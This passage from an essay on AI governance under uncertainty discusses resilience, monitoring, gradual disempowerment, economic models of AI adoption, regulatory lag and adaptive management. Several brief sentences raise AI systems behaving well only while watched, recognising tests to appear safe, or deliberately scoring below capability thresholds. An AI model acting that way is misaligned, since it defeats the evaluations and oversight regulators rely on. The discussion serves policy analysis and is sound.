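Warnings also help only if people find out what caused them. In the same debate, one commenter complained that developers already see failures growing and patch them one at a time without addressing the underlying problem. Another asked developers to show near-zero failure on present safety tests before advancing frontier capabilities. A third worried that this target would encourage researchers to treat a falling failure rate as progress in itself. If a patch stops the visible failures but leaves their cause, the rate falls and developers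 lose the warning.

### Absorbing harm instead of preventing it

People who expect warnings still have to decide what to prepare for. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, which is the ability of a society or system to absorb harm and recover. He argued that societies become safer largely through trial and error, and that requiring proof of safety before any trial also blocks discoveries that would have protected people. Resources used to prepare for a danger that never arrives are also unavailable for other dangers that do. Wildavsky favoured anticipation for dangers that people understand well and can predict.

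Wildavsky challenges the assumption behind strict prevention, that people can usually tell in advance which trials to forbid. This matters for AI because stopping its development would also do harm, for example by delaying or preventing medical discoveries. But trial and error makes people safer only when they survive most of the errors. Wildavsky's general argument doesn't show that people could recover from every error, so it can't settle whether they would survive errors with superhuman AI.

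Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give reasons to think they would be. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform work because organisations had to change around them. However capable an AI system is, people have to put it in charge of something before it has power, and they are slower to do so where mistakes would do serious harm. A system that badly misread its instructions would probably fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore deny the sharp difference between Before and After. They prefer resilience to policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because such restrictions create single points of failure.

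The account of slow adoption fits a hospital or a bank better than an AI company. At Anthropic, Claude came to write most of the merged code in little more than a year. Slow adoption elsewhere gives less protection against an error that begins inside an AI company.

Resilience also takes work, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how society could build it. The paper starts with the falling cost of AI. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more people can build a given capability, and some will release it without safeguards. This makes AI harder to control at its source, so society also needs to reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread.

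Bernardi and colleagues divide this adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal plans to use AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training employees to spot such emails and by limiting who can open the most sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones can make the stolen material less useful to a foreign buyer. Society would repeat a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and measuring the results. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep this cycle going "resilience", using the word more broadly than to mean recovery from harm.

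Each added obstacle between a dangerous capability and its worst result makes more errors survivable. Bernardi and colleagues thus weaken the premise that there is no second attempt, at least for harms that unfold in several steps. But they also warn that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that some risks could cause permanent damage if they go unchecked even for a while. Society can know about a danger for decades before it acts effectively, as it did with smoking.

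Barak also favours several chances to stop an attack. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that detection is more important than prevention, and he borrows a former colleague's remark that the alarm, not the lock, protects a house from burglars. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs to get past a model's refusals only once, but has to avoid detection on every query. Monitoring also lets a company investigate suspicious requests without refusing the many biologists who ask similar questions for good reasons.

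Monitoring offers another argument against the claim that there is no second attempt, since a monitor that misses one query may catch the next. It works best against plans that take many steps and leave time to intervene. It offers less protection from an AI that needs only one unnoticed act, or that has learned to behave well while someone is watching.

Barak further argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. Modern North Korea, with its nuclear weapons, might well have ruled the world if someone had moved it 200 years into the past. Today it is poor and isolated because other states are stronger. On this view, the damage an unaligned AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, so no fixed level of ability marks the start of After. The present balance could hold if defenders keep more intelligence on their side than attackers have.

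The comparison assumes that the defenders' AI works as intended and doesn't fail at the same time as the attackers'. North Korea's rivals have their own governments, but AI systems trained in similar ways may share a flaw. Barak concedes in the debate over the book that humanity could go extinct if all the models built into society's infrastructure suddenly turned malicious together. He also doesn't trust society to adapt on its own. Commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre roughly a hundredfold, and he doesn't expect society to have that long to adapt to AI.

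### Losing the power to correct

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if Barak is right, failures are visible and no AI ever tries to seize power. On its account, economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Being needed also gives them influence, since a government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers can't wholly ignore them. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply would weaken both kinds of influence.

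In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most labour, most people would lose their main source of income and with it much of their power over what the economy produces. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. People also have less reason to train for work that a machine may soon do, which could speed up automation.

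States might change in a similar way. Governments funded by oil can be less responsive to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its people, but automated forces might not refuse. In culture, ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can keep an idea going without human believers, it can do more harm and still survive.

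Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them for taxes. Meanwhile, companies made rich by AI could spend money on influencing the government and public opinion.

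This is hard to manage because there may be no particular error to correct. Every firm or ministry that hands a task to AI may benefit, and every AI system may do what its owner asks. The economy may grow quickly, which would help to hide the loss of influence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each generation of AI reduces people's remaining influence by 5%. No single step would look like an emergency, but after 20 generations people would have only about 36% of the influence they began with.

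In the earlier calculation, a society that had survived 19 generations was as able as ever to deal with the next. In this argument, each step also reduces people's ability to reverse earlier ones. This can happen even if progress is smooth, because the argument doesn't require a sudden jump. Of the four conditions for management, the lasting ability and will to correct errors is most at risk. Timely detection is also at risk, since the usual signs of prosperity may be misleading.

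*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. It recommends doing much of the risk management downstream, by overseeing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met. That would relieve hardship, but the example of the state income suggests that a policy can meet people's needs while damaging their influence.

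Kulveit and colleagues propose that governments and researchers measure human influence directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems. They also suggest limits on AI's authority, taxes on the revenue it generates, faster democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect the limits to be mainly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the value of what it forbids, and countries that restrain themselves may lose ground to those that don't. They think people can still intervene, but that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

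### Whether people would resist

The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all economically important work. If people are still needed for enough work, they keep much of their influence. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others, but Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI may also take the jobs displaced workers would otherwise move to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, which implies that this would take decades at least. That would leave more time to correct errors, though people might not use it.

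Governments that depend on revenue other than taxes don't always become unresponsive to their people. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil. This is a reason for hope, but the comparison is imperfect because Norway still needed its people to work, pay taxes and staff the state. Owning shares in AI companies, which has been suggested as a way for people to keep their power, may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

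Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. He argues that their account includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would hold it back, so it shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in reality people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight over it. He cites the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through. Jedlička expects the future to branch and sometimes reverse in ways that present trends don't show.

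Jedlička also thinks that people may react strongly to advanced AI before it arrives, just because they expect it. Similarly, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. He calls this kind of break in social life a "social singularity", and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from the technology itself. If he is right, people are less likely to lose power gradually and quietly, but the result may still be unsafe. Political conflict could lead to good rules or make governments race to build AI that gives them an advantage over their opponents.

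Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and checks between institutions, but they claim that these remedies become weaker as AI replaces the people who use them. A general strike, for example, loses much of its power once the strikers are easy to replace. Jedlička's criticism is therefore most convincing for the early stages, when employers still need workers and governments still need officials and soldiers.

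The timing of resistance may thus matter more than whether it happens. People have the most power to change course early, when there is still little evidence of harm and many of them are enjoying the benefits. If they act then, they may give up useful technology to avoid a danger that would never have come, but by the time the harm is obvious, they may no longer have enough influence to stop it.

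## Formal models of when to act while still learning

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is often easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city in 1905 could have planned for cars at little cost, but had no reason to expect smog. By 1965 it had evidence of the harm, but it had already built its motorways.

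The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's, in which acting early risks locking in the wrong measures and waiting risks leaving people exposed. The speed of AI development makes this dilemma harder. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, but evidence about a frontier model can go out of date before anyone depends on the model, because its developer has already replaced it. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that earlier technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use, which gave regulators time that they may not have now.

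Both dilemmas involve a drawback on each side but offer no way to weigh one against the other. Economists have tried to weigh them with formal models. The results differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about whether people learn of harm by waiting or by using the technology, and whether people can stop using it afterwards.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a powerful but possibly dangerous technology gradually. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back to the old one. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but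 people grow more confident with each year that it won't.

In the simplest case, where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *pλη* [ *Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ) ]

The left side is what the sector gains now, its output with the new technology (*Q*ₙ) minus its output with the old (*Q*ₒ). The right side is the expected loss. It is the product of the current belief that the technology is dangerous (*p*), the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive (*λ*), the chance that the sector would be stuck (*η*), and the loss from being stuck. That last term, in the brackets, is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which all future damage exceeds the new technology's output. Here *δ* is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the growth rates of output with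 the old and new technologies, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. They chose twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts in order to include lesser misuses. If the technology is dangerous, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the discount rate is 4%. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of danger to about 8%, and forty would lower it to about 3%. The best policy takes about 40 years to bring the technology into every sector if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

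A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities, which makes it worse to be stuck with. The formula divides future damage by *ρ* − *g*ₙ, which is 0.014 in the slower case and 0.002 in the faster one, so lasting damage counts seven times as much in the faster case. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This applies only to the riskier sectors. Where damage would be smaller than output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, though still not everywhere at once. With the same numbers, the safest sectors should switch after about 9 years in the faster case and about 18 in the slower one.

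The size of the effect depends heavily on the growth rate being only just below the discount rate. If growth were higher than the discount rate, the value of the future would be infinite, so the model can't be used for an economy in which AI raises growth to 10% a year. In the model, the technology also improves at the same pace however few sectors use it, so slow adoption does not reduce the risk of an accident inside an AI company.

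Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy. In the model, a tax on use, set separately for each sector, would correct this, but a government would need detailed knowledge of the possible harm to set it. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record elsewhere.

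### Learning by use

Waiting may teach people very little if the harm appears only once the technology is in use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes this objection to Acemoglu and Lensman, whose assumption he calls "lab learning". Laboratory tests can reveal a direct fault, but they can't easily show how people will change their behaviour. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless at first but have broader effects once it is widely used.

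Gans reduces the problem to two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to use AI, from none of its possible uses (*x* = 0) to all of them (*x* = 1). If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm comes to light is also *x*. If none does, the planner's estimate of the chance that AI is harmful falls from *p* to

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *x*) / [*p*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *p*]

Suppose the planner's estimate starts at 35%. If the planner uses AI at half its possible scale and sees no sign of harm, the estimate falls to about 21%, but it stays the same if the planner doesn't use AI at all.

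Some invented numbers show what follows. Let full use of AI bring a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The planner cares equally about both periods. The best level of use in the first period is then:

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn anything | If use is reversible | If use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | Two-thirds |
| 26% | None | Full | Just under half |
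| 35% | None | Full | None |

If there is a 35% chance that AI is harmful, full use has an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period, since the expected damage is 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 and the benefit is 1. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it isn't, in which case the planner gains another 1 in the second period. This expected gain of 0.65 outweighs the first-period loss, provided the planner can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. If AI proves harmful and can't be withdrawn, the planner suffers the damage in both periods and can't act on what the first revealed.

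Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious. A planner who puts the risk of harm at 20% would use AI everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but does better to hold back a third of the uses and expand later if no harm appears. A slightly pessimistic planner, who puts the risk at 26%, becomes less cautious and tries AI at a limited scale because the trial may justify wider use. Gans therefore claims only that the case for full and immediate use depends on being able to stop, not that irreversible technologies should always wait.

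"Reversible" here means only that the planner can end the use of AI in the second period, not that the damage from the first can be undone. The numbers make sense only if people can survive damage of 4, so the advice to learn by using AI doesn't extend to errors from which nobody could recover.

### Testing on some people first

A government can also let a limited number of people use a system before anyone else does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how many. In their model a developer sells a system that benefits its users but may harm everyone, and the harm rises with the number of users. A regulator first either allows full release or requires a test with a limited number of users. When the results are in, the regulator approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. If the expected harm of immediate release exceeds the benefit,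 the best number of test users is

*m* = *κ* × min{ (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1−*α*)), 1 }

*N* is the whole population, and *κ* is the number of users that would make the test certain to produce information. A smaller test with *m* users has a (*m*/*κ*)^*α* chance of producing it, with *α* between 0 and 1, so each extra user raises that chance by less than the one before. *Λ* (lambda) is the expected benefit of making an informed decision later, divided by the expected net harm of letting one more person use the system today.

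In a country of a million people where 100,000 test users would guarantee a result, the formula with *α* = ½ and *Λ* = 0.1 gives a test with 25,000 users and a 50% chance of learning something. If testing is more dangerous and *Λ* falls to 0.05, the best test has only 6,250 users and a 25% chance. Greater danger therefore calls for a smaller test, even though a smaller test makes the regulator more likely to learn nothing.

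Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this rule to a tax because developers tend to be more optimistic than regulators. A tax on harm won't deter a developer that is sure its system is harmless, since the developer doesn't expect to pay. The regulator could instead tax the harm it expects, but to set the right tax it would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate their worries. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes. But the model measures society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is wrong about the danger, the rule will impose that mistake on everyone.

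When release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend allowing the system if its expected benefits outweigh the expected harm and forbidding it otherwise. They model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so a test would produce information with no later use. Gans keeps the second period, so a limited trial can still help the planner decide about everyone who hasn't yet adopted the technology. Their advice differs because of this modeling choice, and neither paper has evidence about which approach is more realistic.

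Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example of limited release. It resembles the first stage of their rule, but Anthropic restricted its own product. In the second stage, a regulator decides whether to allow wider release.

### Keeping options open

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by use. In its model, nobody can reverse an increase in the scale of a technology, and the firm in charge may know more than the regulator. The firm may also gain more than society from a success, or suffer less from a failure. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result. They prove that this policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's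 scale in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

The proof depends on what happens when the firm goes slower than it has to. A firm with so much to gain will hold back only if it thinks waiting could reveal something bad enough to matter. Society has even more reason to avoid that outcome, so it also benefits from the firm's caution. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the cap later, which makes the cap more credible than a threat it would be reluctant to carry out. The proof doesn't give a number for the cap, because that depends on how likely the regulator thinks harm is and how bad it would be.

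Restraint has what economists call option value, because people who don't scale up now can still choose to stop later. With the invented numbers used for Gans's model and a 26% chance of harm, a planner who can withdraw AI expects a total gain of 0.70 over the two periods, while one who can't withdraw it expects only about 0.14, even after choosing the best level of use. The ability to withdraw is therefore worth 0.56, more than half the benefit that AI brings in one period. A hospital might sensibly spend a good deal on keeping its staff able to work without AI, even if it never has to switch the system off.

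Stopping is easier if there is something else to switch to. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where early choices driven by military needs steered the industry away from designs that might have been safer. He recommends public funding for several approaches to AI, including ones the market neglects, so that regulators have an alternative if the main approach turns out to be harmful.

Winter and Bullock want governments to keep a different option, which is to regulate well later. They would build the capacity now, before anyone knows which rules to make, because expert institutions take a long time to build. Their list includes reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They expect the burden on AI companies to be negligible and the cost to fall mainly on taxpayers. That seems right for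 training officials, but less so for mandatory testing, which could delay a release. A government that has the capacity may also still choose not to act.

### What assumed numbers cannot settle

Nobody has measured the main quantities in these models, such as the chance that AI will prove harmful or the share of its uses that people could reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman say there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about their own parameter values and ask readers to interpret the conclusions cautiously. Their figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate how the model behaves and shouldn't be used as a timetable. Proofs are more reliable than these illustrations, but they apply only where their assumptions hold.

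Researchers can reach different conclusions when they return to the same question. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), an earlier version of the paper on limited testing, found that regulatory approval or mandatory testing was not enough to reach the best outcome, and recommended combining mandatory testing with liability for harm. By 2026 the same researchers had concluded that testing followed by approval could reach the best outcome without liability. The earlier advice wasn't necessarily wrong, but a legislator who had followed it would have written a different law from one who followed the later version.

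The models also assume much of what people dispute about AI. In both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's, a lack of bad news counts as good news. This is reasonable for a drug, which can't change its behaviour when tested, but less so for an AI system that can recognise a test and would try to appear safe. Suppose a planner starts with a 35% estimate of harm, and a harmful system has a one in ten chance of revealing itself in a given period. A period without incident then lowers the estimate only to about 33%. A planner who believed the chance of exposure was nine in ten would lower it to about 5% on the same evidence, and might confidently approve a dangerous system.

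Still, a model can help identify the assumptions an argument depends on. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". Gans's analysis implies that this is good advice for harms that show up in use and that people can survive and stop. Applying it to AI in general assumes that all the serious harms are of that kind, and the models provide no evidence that they are.

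### When rules lag behind

Most of these models let the planner act as soon as new evidence arrives. Real regulators face a response lag. If capability doubles every *D* months and a rule takes *L* months to change, capability grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

Suppose a rule takes 24 months to change. If capability doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates for the length of tasks that AI systems can handle, it grows 64-fold in that time. If it doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the amount of computing used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in 24 months.

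| Months to change a rule | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 | 64-fold | 11-fold |

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, which nobody knows precisely and which may not stay constant. Task length is also only one proxy for capability. A system that can handle tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as clever, and it may still be poor at short, unfamiliar tasks.

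Task length alone does not measure risk, which also depends on who has access to a system, what safeguards surround it and how well its possible targets can defend themselves. If breaking into a certain network takes a skilled person ten hours, growth in task length from one hour to eight may make little difference to that network, but the next doubling, to sixteen hours, may matter a great deal. If defenders use the same systems to repair the network first, even 64-fold growth might leave it no less safe.

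A law against fraud applies whether the fraudster uses a pen or an AI agent. The lag does the most damage to rules that specify a particular technique, test or level of ability, as many technical safeguards do.

### Shortening the lag, slowing the technology or deciding in advance

The formula depends only on the ratio of *L* to *D*, so halving the time it takes to change a rule has the same effect as doubling the time it takes capability to double. With a 24-month lag and a four-month doubling time, either change reduces the growth from 64-fold to 8-fold. The two changes have very different drawbacks and fail in different ways.

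Governments can shorten the regulatory lag without restricting useful technology. Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would help, since officials who already have the information and the legal power can skip several steps. But a quick decision can be a bad one, and companies can't easily comply with rules that change every few months. The lag also has a minimum length, because somebody has to understand a new danger before writing a rule about it, and that takes time however efficient the government is.

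Slowing the technology gives everyone more time but delays its benefits. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in the world, which accumulates every month, from the danger of moving to a more powerful one, which comes with each advance. Spreading the same advances over a longer period increases the first danger without reducing the second. In this model, a slowdown therefore helps only if safety research reduces the danger in the meantime.

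Gan examines a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below roughly 1% and to delay AI development by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. The numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group expects companies going at full speed to take 18 months to get from AI that can automate all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and it puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% if they do. To stay under the ceiling, safety research would have to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so the research would take at least 17 of the 30 months available (the original 18 plus the year's delay).

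But the company also needs time and computing power to develop the models. Gan's main solution is for it to do only safety research at first, and then the same development it would have done had it gone ahead at full speed. Because its computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late can do this development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises this way, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

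The outcome depends on how productive safety research is, which, as Gan says, nobody has measured in these terms. If it were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the six halvings would take about 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy. It would then have to accept more danger or a longer delay, and might not find out which until much of that time had passed.

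A third remedy is to settle the response before the change happens, as with Xavier's proposal that certain abilities should automatically trigger tighter access or a suspension. The political argument then no longer adds to the lag, because people have already had it. Several AI companies have adopted such thresholds in their own policies. A trigger works only if the safeguards are ready when it goes off and if it is based on a measure that keeps pace with the danger.

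*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how a trigger can become a poor measure of what it is supposed to track. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶. Both numbers made sense while developers improved their models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power. Developers have since found that models can also do better by using more computing power to reason while they answer. A model below the training threshold might therefore be more capable than one above it.

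The AI Act allows for some of this. The European Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities, and it must keep the criteria up to date. Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the text suggests, because regulators have limited staff and a number gives them a clear cutoff. A trigger based on tested abilities would measure the danger more directly, but testing is harder than counting operations, and a model that detects the test may deliberately score below the threshold.

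## The record of adaptive management in other fields

Formal models usually assume that regulators will gather evidence and then act on it. Managers of fisheries, rivers and forests have tried to do both since the 1970s, under the name of adaptive management, and researchers have counted how often they succeeded.

### Running a policy as an experiment

The ecologist C. S. Holling set out adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed it further. Nobody can reliably predict how a fish stock will respond to a new policy, so managers should run the policy as an experiment. They state what they expect, act, measure the result and adjust. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, distinguishes this from monitoring more closely and reacting to surprises. Managers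 first build a model of the river or fishery, which helps them discard hopeless policies and see which gaps in their knowledge matter. They then design an experiment to fill those gaps.

Sometimes the model is useful by itself. After engineers dammed the Kootenai River, in Montana and British Columbia, its white sturgeon stopped producing enough young. Walters and a colleague found that the timing of the decline fitted the theory that lower summer flows caused it. The loss of quiet backwaters should have caused a decline many years earlier, and a loss of nutrients several years later. Managers could therefore avoid paying to fertilise the river for the sturgeon.

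Often, several theories fit the past equally well, and managers have to choose between the action that looks best now and the one that would teach them most. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, describe two approaches. In passive adaptive management, managers adopt the policy that looks best, watch what happens and update their views. In active adaptive management, they also choose some actions to learn from them.

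The Columbia River in the north-western United States shows the difference. Dam operators there let more water through in spring to carry young salmon to the sea faster, so that predators have less time to eat them. In the 1990s this cost more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. A passive approach would keep the policy in place every year and track the salmon. But hatcheries, habitats and conditions at sea were changing too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of young salmon survive in each of the first four years and 12% in each of the next four, purely because conditions at sea improve. If managers introduce the extra water in year five, survival will rise by two percentage points and they may credit the water. If they instead release it every other year from the start, survival will average 11% both with and without it, showing that the water made no difference.

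Walters recommended this kind of deliberate variation, which would also have saved some of the lost electricity. But if the water does help, fewer salmon survive in the years without it. Westgate and colleagues add that the passive version is often cheaper and makes sense when further knowledge would barely improve the decision.

An AI company has the same choice when it introduces a safeguard. If it protects every account on the same day and misuse falls, the safeguard may have worked, or criminals may have moved to a rival's product. Protecting a random half of the accounts first would help show which explanation is right, but would leave the other half exposed for longer.

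### How often managers completed the cycle

Walters took part in 25 adaptive management planning exercises over 20 years. Seven led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed, with adequate controls and repetition. In two other cases nobody could find a practical experiment to run. The rest ended without a visible result or went on refining their models indefinitely. These cases come from one practitioner and are not a representative sample, but Walters advocated the method and had no obvious reason to understate its success.

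In October 2011, Westgate and colleagues found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation, and read the 316 that gave it the most emphasis. Only 61 claimed to have put it into practice, in 54 projects. Of these projects, 27 had quantitative results, and 13 compared their results with a model of how the system worked. Most of the 13 lasted ten years or less.

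Thirteen out of 54 projects is a fairer measure of how many completed the scientific part of the cycle. The 61 articles make up under 5% of the total, but that isn't a success rate, because many of the other articles never set out to report a project. Thirteen out of 54 may still be too low, since some managers describe their work only in technical reports, and another 58 articles described projects that were just starting. *Adaptive management where are we now*, a separate review, also quotes researchers who report few practical successes.

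The fullest case that Westgate and colleagues found was the management of ducks and other waterfowl in the United States, which had run for 25 years. Officials set hunting rules each year using competing models that predict bird numbers. After the next survey, they give more weight to the models that came closest. If one model predicts 8 million mallards and another 7 million, and the survey finds 7.1 million, the second model will count for more in the next year's rules. Waterfowl suit this method unusually well because the same question comes up every year and a bad rule lasts only one season.

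Regulators outside conservation have also struggled. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that practised what they call planned adaptation, which means committing in advance to review a rule and making a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. They examined 32 reported initiatives, most of them in health, safety and the environment, and found five that qualified. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that anyone had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects, while others did the studies but left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of evaluations of its past rules, but the staff interviewed didn't know of any that had led to a revision. McCray and colleagues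 collected their cases informally and say that others may exist.

Their most developed example is air quality. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main standards every five years. Agency scientists summarise the new evidence, a committee of outside specialists checks the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to recommend a change. This separation is meant to keep policy pressures out of the scientific assessment. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on airborne particles to inform the reviews. The particle standard had originally covered particles of all sizes. When studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness, the agency limited particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5.

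This was a major success. According to figures that McCray and colleagues cite, controlling these particles accounts for about two-thirds of the estimated benefits of all US regulation, though such estimates are very uncertain. Yet the agency missed its deadlines, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed.

### Why the cycle stalls

Monitoring is expensive, especially when an experiment needs many sites. Animal populations may take a decade or two to respond fully, so present users bear the cost of knowledge that will mainly help the next generation. Economists usually discount distant benefits. At a rate of 3% a year, a benefit of $1 million in 20 years is worth about $550,000 today, and Walters notes that experiments seldom look worthwhile at that rate or higher.

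Walters also thinks that people often use cost as an excuse not to experiment. Power plants on the Hudson River killed young fish that they drew in with their cooling water. The operators could have coordinated their refuelling shutdowns so that the number of fish killed rose and fell on a two-year cycle, which would have shown how much the plants affected the population. This would have cost several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers instead, which could have cost $1 billion. If there was even a 10% chance that the operators would have to build the towers, the expected cost of carrying on as before was about $100 million. The coordinated shutdowns would also have been easy to stop, whereas the towers would have been effectively permanent. Walters advises managers facing an irreversible choice to look for a reversible trial that resembles it.

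Agency staff often say they have to sound certain to keep their credibility with politicians. According to Walters, fisheries scientists routinely presented their estimates with more confidence than the data justified, because they feared the industry would seize on the highest figure in any range. But an agency that claims to know the answer can't easily propose an experiment to find out. Westgate and colleagues report a similar fear of admitting ignorance among senior officials and politicians.

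Delay can be rational for the official in charge. Decisive action provokes complaints at once, while the harm from waiting comes later, perhaps under a successor. Sometimes the problem goes away. More research is a respectable reason to wait, and it suits researchers who need funding. In seven of Walters's cases, managers spent years after the first model on data collection and more elaborate modelling, and never ran an experiment.

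Better models often couldn't have settled the question. Off British Columbia, fewer hatchery-bred salmon survived at sea from the mid-1970s onwards. Hatcheries had been releasing more fish, but the ocean had also changed over the same period, so a model based on either cause could fit the data. Changing the number of fish released could have distinguished the two causes, but it might have cost $10 million to $100 million a year in lost fishing.

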